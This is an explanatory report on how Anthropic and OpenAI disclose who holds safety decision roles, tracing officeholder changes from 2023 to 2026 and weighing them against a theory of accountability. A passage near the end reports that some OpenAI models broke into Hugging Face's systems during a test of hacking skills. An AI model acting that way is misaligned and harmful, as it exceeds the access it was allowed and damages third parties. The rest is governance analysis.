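# Public disclosure of who holds safety decision authority at AI developers

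## Safety decision roles and what a developer can disclose about them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are documents that set out what would make a model too dangerous to release, or even to continue training, and what the company would do about it. Developers assign the work of applying a framework to the chief executive, an officer with a special title, a committee or the board. These posts are safety decision roles, and whoever holds one at a given time is its officeholder.

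Some developers name the people who hold safety decision roles. Others disclose only a job title or the name of a committee. At times a post has stood empty or passed to someone new without any announcement. Safety frameworks are largely company rules that staff apply to their own company's products, so outsiders have an obvious reason to ask who holds these roles, though it is less clear how much they gain from the answer.

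### How a safety framework works

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted eleven other companies that had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks.

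OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the clearest example of the mechanism. The company tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. For each area, it identifies how a model could lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then sets two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. Staff test the model and write one report on its capabilities and another on the planned safeguards, and then someone has to judge whether the safeguards match the danger.

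The tests don't settle this by themselves. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on a few days of internal test results together with expert assessments. Only on 1 September, after further tests, did it state that Astra met the threshold, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. By then the first, tentative finding had already cost a good deal: OpenAI had paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. So somebody made an expensive call on incomplete evidence. OpenAI's statement dates the call to the previous night and attributes it to "us". (The company also announced in August that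 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the arrangements of the 2025 version may not last.)

Anthropic leaves even more to judgement. The company concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low, and warns that developers may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment. It also commits to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, which no test could determine.

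The people who make these decisions work for a company whose money is at stake. According to Williams and Freund, one reason Anthropic overhauled the policy in February 2026 was that the old version gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

### Advising, deciding, overseeing and hearing complaints

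Developers divide safety authority into at least four kinds and often give them to different people, so a reader of these documents needs a more specific question than "Who is in charge of safety?"

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee of company leaders, reviews the reports on each model and recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI says its leadership can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". At Anthropic, "internal subject matter experts" assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers of its models. Other staff then comment on the draft.

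People in more senior roles hold the power to decide. OpenAI gives all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk, to "the CEO or a person designated by them". At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the RSP, "will make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. The chief executives are publicly known, but an outsider may not know who Anthropic's RSO is or the identity of anyone OpenAI's chief executive has designated to decide.

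The boards oversee safety decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of directors, can review decisions and demand reports, and the board "may reverse a decision". Anthropic's chief executive and RSO must promptly send their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors. Usually the board and the trust are only notified, but both must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the danger anyway.

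Last, someone has to receive complaints from employees who think the company is breaking its own rules. OpenAI directs these employees to its Raising Concerns Policy. Anthropic employees can go to the RSO or to an executive who is not the RSO's subordinate. If the complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

The value of a name therefore depends a great deal on the role. Anthropic's RSO approves releases, interprets the policy and receives complaints about breaches of it, so an outsider would learn a lot from that one name, and much less from the name of one SAG member. A prominent title can carry little formal power. OpenAI created the post of Head of Preparedness to lead its work on catastrophic risks, but the post does not appear in the appendix that sets out who recommends, decides and oversees. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026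 document on its legal obligations, lists the title among those who may propose changes to the text. The holder may still have great influence in practice, but readers cannot tell from the documents.

### Degrees of disclosure

A developer can tell the public about an officeholder in four degrees:

- Nothing. The public does not learn that the role exists.
- A title or committee only. The public knows that there is an RSO or a SAG, and perhaps what it does, but not who is in it.
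- A person named once, for instance in a blog post, with no undertaking to say when that changes.
- A person named, with notice of every change. The developer states publicly when an officeholder arrives, moves or leaves.

A company can disclose to different degrees for different roles, and disclosure of the third degree goes out of date. OpenAI's framework does not name the members of the SAG, who serve one-year terms and can be reappointed, and whose chair is supposed to rotate. If OpenAI published the full membership and never updated the list, a reader eighteen months later would know who had been members but not which of them still were.

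Giving notice of every change may be less burdensome than it sounds, since both companies already do something similar for their documents. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of the RSP, with a log of changes, by the day it takes effect. By early December 2026, it had a public page with the successive versions and marked-up comparisons (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI allows itself 30 days to publish material changes to its governance framework. Neither company makes a similar promise about personnel changes in the governance sections of these documents.

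A developer could give a regulator a complete list of names without publishing any of them. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the publicly available summary of the safety and security framework it keeps under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so a fuller document exists. In the summary, the company assigns legal responsibility to two corporate entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC for California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU code, and otherwise uses job titles. Staff may need to know names even if the public doesn't, since Anthropic's employees, for example, would struggle to take a complaint to the RSO without some way of finding out who that is.

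### Vacancy, reassignment and disclosure lag

A vacancy is a period in which a safety decision role exists but no one holds it. In a reassignment, the powers pass to another person or post, and someone remains responsible for the work throughout, even if the old title disappears. Chen (2026) reported in July 2026, in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over from the departing head. On that account, the change was a reassignment. Objecting to one person holding both jobs is different from objecting that nobody is doing the safety job.

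Reorganisations can be hard to classify from outside. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI said that the team remained. This dispute was over whether a whole team still existed, which is much easier to observe than who holds a single post.

Disclosure lag is the time between a change of officeholder and the day the public could learn of it. If an officer leaves on 1 March and the first public sign is a company statement on 15 May, the lag is 75 days. A newspaper story also ends the lag, though it is no substitute for notice from the developer. Outsiders often don't know the date of the change, so they can only estimate a range for the lag. If a company names one officer in January and a different one in September, with nothing public in between, the handover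 could have happened at any point in those eight months, so the lag is between zero and eight months.

Outsiders can also easily confuse an empty post with one whose holder the developer does not name. Anthropic's policy describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff", which would read the same whether or not anyone held the post. Publishing a name once isn't enough, because the person may have left since. Outsiders can tell the difference only if the developer regularly announces changes, including awkward ones.

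Whether a post is vacant or its holder is unnamed matters because an unnamed officer can still refuse to approve a release. How much harm a vacancy does depends on the kind of authority the post carries. If the SAG had no chair, OpenAI's leadership could, under its own rules, go on deciding without the group. If Anthropic had no RSO, one of the two people who must approve a Risk Report would be missing. On a strict reading of the policy, that should stop the approval, but a company in a hurry might conclude that the chief executive can decide alone. The policy's governance section has no rule for an acting officer.

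### What accountability requires

Both developers present their governance rules as a source of accountability, a term that is often used loosely. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, defines it more narrowly, which makes it easier to test. An actor is accountable to a forum if the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a superior, a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and a body other than the forum may impose them. But Bovens argues that if no consequences are possible, the actor is only providing information.

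On this definition, publishing a name is transparency, which Bovens says is not enough because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Announcing who the RSO is does not oblige that person to explain anything to anyone outside the company. It also gives no outsider the power to insist on an answer, so the officer can decline to talk to a journalist who calls.

A name is more useful to a forum that already has powers. A court or parliamentary committee that can summon witnesses can call the person who approved a release, when it might otherwise get whichever spokesperson the company prefers to send. A name also helps a forum pass judgement, provided it comes with dates. Accountability in Bovens's sense is retrospective, and officials often leave before anyone can see how their decisions turned out, which leaves an organisation with what he calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned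 decisions". The current officeholder's name is of little use to a forum examining a release from two years ago, which needs a dated record of changes to see who held the role then.

Only some consequences depend on the public knowing the decision-maker's name. Consequences for a personal reputation do almost by definition, because the public can't praise or blame someone it can't identify. The chief executive and the board can dismiss someone without public disclosure because they already know who works for them, and a fine on the company doesn't require a public name either.

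When many people contributed to a decision, it can be unclear whom to hold to account. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can treat the organisation as a single actor. It can start at the top and hold the chief responsible for everything. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which he finds hard to defend morally except in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by what they did. For an AI developer, treating the organisation as a single actor requires no names, and starting at the top requires only the chief executive's, which is already public.

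Disclosing the other officeholders' names therefore matters mostly for judging individuals, and for that a forum also needs a record of what each person recommended or approved. OpenAI has committed to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations. But an outsider who knew every member's name would still not know who had argued for or against a release.

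## 2023 and 2024: the first named officeholders and the first unannounced change

Anthropic and OpenAI each created a senior safety post in autumn 2023. OpenAI publicly named the holder of its post from the start, then reassigned him the following July without an announcement. Anthropic left its officer's name out of its main publications for about a year, then published the old and new names together when the post changed hands.

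### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic created the RSO in the first version of the RSP, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The role takes up three sentences near the end of a list of procedural commitments. Anthropic made one member of staff responsible for making sure the company carried out the policy properly. This person had to report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust every quarter, "explicitly noting any deficiencies in implementation", and sooner if something went substantially wrong.

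The RSO's job was narrower then than it is now. Today's officer decides jointly with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is adequate, whereas the 2023 commitment covers monitoring and reporting and includes no power to approve or block a release. Under the 2023 plan for the worst case, if staff discovered during training that a model had already passed the next danger level, they were to lock down access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and convene "stakeholders including the CISO and CEO" to decide whether to delete them. The RSO may well have been one of those stakeholders, but Anthropic named only the head of information security and the chief executive.

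Anthropic wrote about the officer in the present tense, which suggests that someone held the post from the first day. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, confirmed this six weeks later. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, he told governments that accountability was necessary and that Anthropic already had an officer who ensured compliance with the RSP and reported to the trust, but he did not name the officer. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a short summary of the policy for the British government, does not mention the officer.

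The earliest traceable public naming of an officeholder came in the summer of 2024. Critics on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, had accused Anthropic of making departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company. In a reply collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, McCandlish introduced himself as an Anthropic cofounder and pointed out that employees could anonymously report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). When a reader asked who handled the complaints, another Anthropic employee replied that they went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who at the time was McCandlish. McCandlish had not mentioned this when he described the reporting line.

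The colleague's reply also named Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, as the board member who would handle complaints from anyone who did not trust the RSO. A reader in the same thread objected that staff with a concern about the chief executive would want a different board member. The employee agreed that it could be uncomfortable and promised to suggest another option. This small exchange is decent evidence that names can be useful even to outsiders with no formal powers. "The board" sounds like an independent check on management, and readers could not have spotted the family connection without a name.

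A reply deep in a comment thread is about the weakest form of disclosure, though. An earlier mention may exist in some interview or thread, but Anthropic did not name McCandlish in a company announcement until October 2024, nearly thirteen months after the policy took effect, when he was giving up the job.

### Madry and the Preparedness team

OpenAI was more forthcoming at first. In autumn 2023 it announced a Preparedness team to work on catastrophic risks, led by Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On the Effective Altruism Forum, leopold, posting on behalf of "some colleagues at OpenAI", described it as the company's main team for testing models and assessing catastrophic risk, and said it would also develop OpenAI's equivalent of an RSP. He gave the first names of two early members, Tejal and Kevin.

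One reader asked him whether senior management would listen if the team concluded in a year or two that OpenAI should stop its research on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work). The reader came back later, disappointed not to have had an answer.

OpenAI supplied part of one on 18 December 2023, when it published the first, "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework. Management could stop, but the Preparedness team had no power to make it do so. OpenAI (2023) divided the work as follows:

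- **The Preparedness team** tested models, forecast risks and kept a scorecard of how dangerous each model was in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act autonomously. It sent a monthly report to the SAG, the company's leadership and the board. It could also propose changes to the framework, and ask for urgent treatment if a severe risk developed quickly.
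- **The SAG** assessed each case that a team submitted. Its chair, who made any final decisions for the group, then passed the case to the leadership with a draft of what to do next. The leadership appointed the chair and the members, in consultation with the board.
- **The chief executive and the board** already had the powers that the 2025 version gives them, so he had the final say unless the directors overruled him. The board was also to receive the documentation without having to ask for it.

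The framework also appeared to set firm limits. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, scored "medium" or lower in every area, and would continue to develop one only if it scored "high" or lower. Madry's team prepared the scores on which these limits depended. But OpenAI gave "approving a change to the Scorecard" as an example of what the SAG chair might recommend to the leadership, so the chief executive could end up deciding both a model's score and what to do about it.

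OpenAI named no one in the document, and its governance section covers the Preparedness team at length without mentioning a head. On paper, Madry had no personal authority. His most valuable power was probably the monthly report, because it went to the directors as well as to the managers who might not like its contents. A determined head of the team could use it to report bad news to the directors, who alone could overrule the chief executive, but a more accommodating one could play that news down, and an outsider would be unlikely to notice.

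In May 2024, two months before OpenAI moved Madry, he gained a second position when the company put him on its new SSC, which was to advise the board on its most important safety decisions. The committee's first members included some of the company's directors, among them the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an April 2025 article in the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, five staff members joined them: Madry, safety lead Lilian Weng, alignment lead John Schulman, head of security Matt Knight and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

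### July 2024, day by day

People outside OpenAI were already watching its safety staff closely. In May the company had disbanded a different team, which worked on long-term risks, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In June a group of current and former employees argued in an open letter that AI companies' governance structures were not enough to restrain the companies.

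Between 16 and 21 July 2024, OpenAI took Madry off the Preparedness team without announcing it. The exact day is not public, but CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, published on Tuesday 23 July, placed the move in the previous week and less than a week before senators sent a letter on Monday 22 July.

On Monday 22 July, a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman about "emerging safety concerns". They asked him to explain by 13 August what OpenAI was doing to meet its public safety commitments, how it judged its progress and how it dealt with cybersecurity threats. CNBC, which had seen the letter, connected it to Madry only through the timing. The senators may well not have known about his move, since the first news story about it appeared the next day. If OpenAI had announced the change at the time, they could have asked who was now in charge of the safety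 work they were asking about.

On Tuesday 23 July, The Information, a technology news site, first reported that OpenAI had reassigned Madry. Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* relayed that he was going to a "bigger role within the research organization" and that, according to an anonymous source, a researcher named Tejal Patwardhan would manage much of the Preparedness team's work. Patwardhan was presumably the "Tejal" who had been on the team since its first weeks.

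Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then responded on X that Madry was working on a "new and v important research project" and that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng were "taking over the preparedness team as part of unifying our safety work". Reuters published a new version of its story centered on Altman's response, *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*, with a note that it had changed the sourcing and recast the text throughout.

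CNBC gave a different account the same day, citing sources who confirmed that OpenAI had "removed" Madry from his role and given him a job focused on AI reasoning. OpenAI told CNBC that he would still do core safety work in the new job.

### What OpenAI explained, and who took over

An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters for its later story that Madry would have a bigger role in the research organisation, and Altman presented the handover as tidying up the company's safety work. This is compatible with CNBC's report that Madry was "removed", since OpenAI may have taken him out of one post to give him a larger one. In these stories, neither OpenAI nor Altman explained why the new project needed Madry in particular, or why he could not stay until the company was ready to announce a successor. Madry did not immediately respond to Reuters.

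The reports on his successor are harder to reconcile. Altman named Candela and Weng, while The Information's source named Patwardhan, though only as the manager of much of the work. Most likely, the two executives took formal charge and Patwardhan ran the team from day to day. Nine months later, Obsolete gave a similar account, in which Candela took over and Patwardhan managed daily operations, but it didn't mention Weng. Candela later called himself the "Former Head of Preparedness" on his LinkedIn page, so he evidently held the title at some point. It is unclear from Altman's post whether he held it from July or what Weng's share of the job was.

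Press coverage left some doubt about whether the change was permanent. Verdict, a business technology site, reported that Madry was leaving the team "temporarily", and Reuters wrote that Candela and Weng would take over "in the meanwhile". Altman did not call the change temporary in the remarks that both outlets quoted. Candela was still in charge the following spring.

The importance of the move is also disputed. A former senior OpenAI employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety job there who was "empowered at all". *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that OpenAI had given Madry's safety responsibilities to a different team and "effectively deprioritized" them.

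The second claim is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement that the same team carried on under new leaders. Showing that OpenAI had given the work a lower priority would take evidence about staff, computing power or the content of the monthly reports, and none of that is public. The first claim comes from one anonymous person and fits oddly with the framework, which gives the head of the team no formal power, but it is plausible. If the former employee was right, Madry's influence came from his standing inside the company, and his successors would not have inherited it with the job. In that case the change of person mattered a lot, and readers could not have learned this from the framework.

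Altman publicly confirmed the reassignment within about a week and named two people who were taking over, so it is a bit unfair to call it secret, as critics sometimes imply. But he confirmed it after a news site had published the story, and nobody outside OpenAI can know whether he would have done so otherwise.

### Anthropic's handover in October 2024

Anthropic changed its own officeholder less than three months later. On 15 October 2024, it published version 2.0 of the RSP. Near the end of the accompanying post, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it said that Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and the chief science officer, would become RSO. He would replace McCandlish, also a cofounder and the chief technology officer, who had "held this role over the last year".

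Anthropic said that McCandlish had overseen the policy's initial implementation and would now concentrate on his main job. It also announced that it was hiring for a new post, Head of Responsible Scaling, to coordinate the many teams needed to carry out the policy. The announcement disclosed that the post was still vacant, a detail outsiders do not usually learn.

Anthropic did not say why it made the change, who chose Kaplan or what day he took over. It also did not say how a chief science officer should handle a conflict between the company's research plans and its safety policy. Both of the first two RSOs held the post alongside a senior executive job. A cofounder has the advantage of being able to get a hearing where a compliance manager might not, but he also has a large personal stake in the company's success.

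Alongside the new policy, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the old one and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had lacked standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have understated what the model could do. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy required.

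Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. That seems right for the three-day delay, but outsiders would find it harder to check for the other lapses. Anthropic extended the interval between tests to six months and concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance, which was the RSO's job. McCandlish had a duty to report such deficiencies to the board and the trust every quarter, but Anthropic did not say whether he had reported these, or whether the review influenced the choice of a new officer. It may not have, since a chief technology officer at a fast-growing AI company has many other reasons to hand over a second job.

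Kaplan's name soon appeared in criticism of the new policy. On *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong page about the new version, a commenter complained that Anthropic's safeguards no longer depended on the results of tests specified in advance, but "on the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan". The same commenter pointed out that the old policy had left room for judgement too. Staff could pause training after a worrying result, decide that the test had been too cautious and write a new one, but they had to update the policy, with the board's approval, before they resumed. The complaint was about the rules and would have applied equally to "the CEO and the RSO", but because it named the two people, anyone could look up their other interests in the company.

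Altman's post and Anthropic's announcement both state who was leaving the role, what he would do next and who was taking over. Neither gives a reason for the change that an outsider could check. The important difference is that Anthropic published its statement unprompted, on its own website and alongside the policy that Kaplan would have to carry out. Anthropic also named a single successor, so readers knew who held the role.

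### Weng's departure

OpenAI's July arrangement did not last long. Weng left the company in November 2024, Obsolete reported, and later joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Schulman had left for Anthropic in August, and Madry had moved to a different job, so three of the five staff members who joined the SSC in May had left the company or their safety post within six months. In September, OpenAI had also announced that Zico Kolter, a director and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee and that Altman was no longer a member.

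Altman had never explained how Weng and Candela divided the leadership of Preparedness, so outsiders could not tell what Weng's exit meant for the team. It might have lost half its leadership, or Candela might already have been running it alone for months.

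## 2025 and 2026: vacancy, appointment and reorganisation at OpenAI

Three people are known to have held the title of Head of Preparedness at OpenAI, and none kept it for a full year. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who took over after OpenAI reassigned Madry in July 2024, moved to other work in the spring of 2025. The position was then vacant for about ten months, until OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. By August, OpenAI had given him a different job. That summer the company also lost its head of safety, disputed a report that it had disbanded the Preparedness team, and slowed work on its most capable model because of the model's hacking abilities.

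### Candela's exit

Candela disclosed the change himself on 14 April 2025, when he wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern three weeks earlier on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. He had gone into management in 2009 and wanted to write code again. His profile now described him as the former Head of Preparedness. The newsletter Obsolete picked up the post and the profile change, asked OpenAI for comment, and ran its story the next day.

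If "three weeks" is about right, Candela changed jobs around 24 March, roughly 21 days before the change was disclosed. That lag is short, but the news came from Candela himself, and he presented the move as a return to coding, so readers had to know his old job to see why it mattered.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had worked closely on the next version of the Preparedness Framework and would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity". The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had recently reorganised, putting "all governance" under the SAG, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years. The role of chair would rotate, with one-year terms. Several teams now shared the preparedness work, each focusing on an area such as capabilities, evaluations or safeguards.

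Agarwal's role, which became public because a reporter had asked about someone else, was arguably bigger news than Candela's move. According to the spokesperson, she was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards a model needed. She had been doing this for two months, since about mid-February.

The dates also make Candela's departure look a little less alarming. Agarwal took charge of governance about five weeks before Candela left, so Candela may have been leaving a job that had already lost much of its responsibility, or OpenAI may have moved the work because it knew he was going. The spokesperson named no successor in the published remarks, which are consistent with either explanation.

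Even staff seem to have had trouble following the arrangements. A former employee wrote to Obsolete that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it, and that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" inside the company. This is one anonymous person's experience, and someone closer to the SAG might have described it differently.

### Who appoints and who decides under the April 2025 framework

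OpenAI published the second version of its framework around noon on 15 April, shortly after Obsolete had asked about Candela. The timing was probably a coincidence, since a 21-page document would have taken longer to write. OpenAI had already given the SAG its advisory role in the beta of December 2023, although Obsolete wrote that the new version introduced the group. The new version mainly changed the balance between the chief executive and the board.

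The 2025 version no longer requires OpenAI's leadership to consult the board when appointing the SAG's chair and members. Altman, or someone he designates, can therefore pick the people who advise him and decline to reappoint them after a year.

This arrangement has a fair defence, since chief executives normally choose their own advisers, and the spokesperson said the terms were short to bring in "fresh and timely perspectives". But an adviser who depends on the chief executive for another term has some reason to be agreeable, and under the beta the directors at least had a chance to object to a weak appointment.

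The 2025 appendix on decision-making also changed how information reaches the board. It no longer requires a monthly report from the Preparedness team, and it gives the team no other duties. Directors no longer have a right to receive the SAG's documentation without asking for it. Instead, OpenAI promises the SSC "visibility into processes" and lets it require reports from the leadership as necessary. That visibility could be extensive or minimal. On a pessimistic reading, directors now have to suspect a problem before they ask for the documentation.

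The SAG does decide some things itself. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a model could lead to catastrophe, and it can ask for deeper tests before it makes a recommendation. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This could matter more than any recommendation, because a model outside the framework skips the rest of the process. The day before the new version of the framework came out, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It told the news site TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it wasn't at the frontier. OpenAI did not say in its reply whether the SAG had made that decision.

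*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, promised "clearer operational guidance" on how the company evaluates, governs and discloses. The guidance on procedure is clearer, but the framework does not name the SAG's chair or other members. The likely reason is that OpenAI thought of the framework as a description of offices and nobody there saw a reason to keep a public list of the people in them. Secrecy is an unlikely explanation, because a spokesperson gave the chair's name to a newsletter on the day of publication.

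### Ten months without a head

The period after Candela may not have been a vacancy. The spokesperson said that the SAG handled governance and several teams shared the technical work. That arrangement would have left little for a Head of Preparedness to do, so a reader in the summer of 2025 could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had abolished the post.

In late December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness. Altman announced the search on X and warned applicants that the job would be stressful from the start. It paid $555,000 a year plus equity. According to the job advertisement, the new head would lead the technical strategy behind the Preparedness Framework. They would build capability tests, threat models and safeguards, combine them into a single process, and make sure that test results informed launch decisions, which other people would still make under the framework.

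The advertisement is decent evidence that spreading the work across teams had not gone as well as OpenAI hoped, because companies don't usually offer half a million dollars for a coordinator when the work is already well coordinated. It is weaker evidence that anything had gone wrong, since the models had improved a good deal since April and the work may have become too much for that arrangement.

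OpenAI's safety process kept running in the meantime. OpenAI later recalled that in June 2025, with no known head in post, it set out extra safeguards because its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. In February 2026, according to OpenAI, it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Scandinaro arrived that same month, so most of the preparation must have happened before he could have had much influence on it.

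The work also had a senior leader while the post was empty. Johannes Heidecke had been head of safety systems since 2024, when he succeeded Lilian Weng, and his responsibilities included the preparedness evaluations, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). He was presumably the "safety organization leader" with whom the SAG was supposed to oversee the framework. But for those ten months OpenAI had nobody whose only job was catastrophic risk, and outsiders cannot tell what such a person would have done differently.

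### Scandinaro's appointment

Altman announced Scandinaro's appointment as Head of Preparedness on X in early February 2026, at about the time it happened. OpenAI had already advertised the job and described its duties. This was the most openly disclosed change in the post since the original appointment. For the first time since Madry's reassignment, outsiders could say with some confidence who held the post.

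He held the role for less than six months. OpenAI seems to have made no comparable announcement when he left it, and the change became public through a newspaper report in August.

### Heidecke leaves

Heidecke, the head of safety, was the first to leave. Zeff (2026) reported in Wired on 10 July 2026, in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, that Heidecke had told staff that week he was leaving. Zeff had seen a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the new structure. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment (the work of making models behave as intended) and became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain would report to Glaese as interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement.

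The safety organisation therefore still had a head after Heidecke left, though only an interim one. Stan pointed out that OpenAI had now put safety under a research lead for the second time in under two years. One argument for this arrangement is that safety staff get involved earlier when they work alongside researchers. The drawback is that disagreements between research and safety now go to one executive who is responsible for both, and people higher up may never hear about them.

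Other safety staff were leaving too. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* dated the resignation of Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist and former head of its mission alignment team, to four days before its story on Heidecke. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) included a single line on Sandhini Agarwal, "who previously led AI safety teams" and who had also left in July.

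Agarwal was the only SAG chair OpenAI had publicly confirmed, and it isn't public whether she was still chair when she left. If she served only the usual one-year term from February 2025, somebody else had already taken over without public notice. If OpenAI had kept her on, the SAG lost its chair a few weeks before the most important case it had yet considered.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team

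In mid-August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to TNW's summary of that report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost their job. Scandinaro was staying at OpenAI and would study the implications of recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that can build better versions of itself.

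Early coverage attributed a mild term for these changes, "streamlining", to OpenAI. The word appears in the headline of Dent (2026), *OpenAI Reportedly Disbanded Its Preparedness Team As Part Of A 'Streamlining' Process*, published on 17 August.

The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to "Saachi Jain, our head of safety". TNW put the denial at the top of its article, left the original text in place, and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. It added that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report, and that OpenAI had never before named the executive overseeing this work.

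The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. The *Financial Times* reported that senior staff in separate teams had taken over separate risks, and OpenAI also described separate leaders for separate risks. TNW concluded that this arrangement was not in dispute. In its statement to TNW, OpenAI did not mention Scandinaro or any other Head of Preparedness, so it did not contradict the news about him.

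Whether OpenAI still has a Preparedness team remains in dispute. OpenAI did not say in its statement whether the people working on the three risks share a manager below Jain, a budget or a regular meeting. "Disbanded" seems a fair word if each of the three leaders runs a group inside a different department and reports to Jain only on this subject, but not if they and their staff still work together and have only lost their overall leader. Both parties could be sincere, since OpenAI may use "Preparedness team" for everyone who works on the framework, whatever their department.

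OpenAI had described a similar arrangement in April 2025, after Candela left, when several teams shared the work and the post of head was no longer publicly visible. Eight months later, the company was advertising for a head. The 2026 version is easier to follow because it divides the work by type of risk and puts a named executive, Jain, in charge, although Jain also runs the rest of safety systems.

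It is also unclear whether her appointment is permanent. In July she was interim head of safety systems, and in August the spokesperson called her "our head of safety". OpenAI may have made her permanent in between, or the spokesperson may have left out "interim". The difference matters slightly because an interim head who wants the permanent job is in a weaker position to refuse something her superiors want.

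TNW described a reasonable case for splitting up a central risk team. Other departments can send warnings to such a team and then forget about them, and moving the analysts next to the engineers might get those warnings heard. Against this, TNW argued that a named team had previously "owned that call" when a model reached a dangerous level, so people could point to it afterwards. This overstates the team's role, because its staff supplied evidence for a decision that other people made. If the team did disappear, that would weaken the evidence more than the authority to act on it.

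### The August slowdown

OpenAI had to use that authority within days of the reported break-up. It was already dealing with an accident in which some of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software for other developers, during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI stopped several kinds of internal work in response. Then, in early August, tests showed that Astra, a model not involved in the break-in, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

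Under the written procedure, the SAG should have judged from the test results whether Astra had crossed the threshold, or asked for more research, and then advised Altman or his designee, who would decide. The procedure also has a fast track for emergencies, in which the SAG handles the report urgently and its chair coordinates an immediate response with the leadership.

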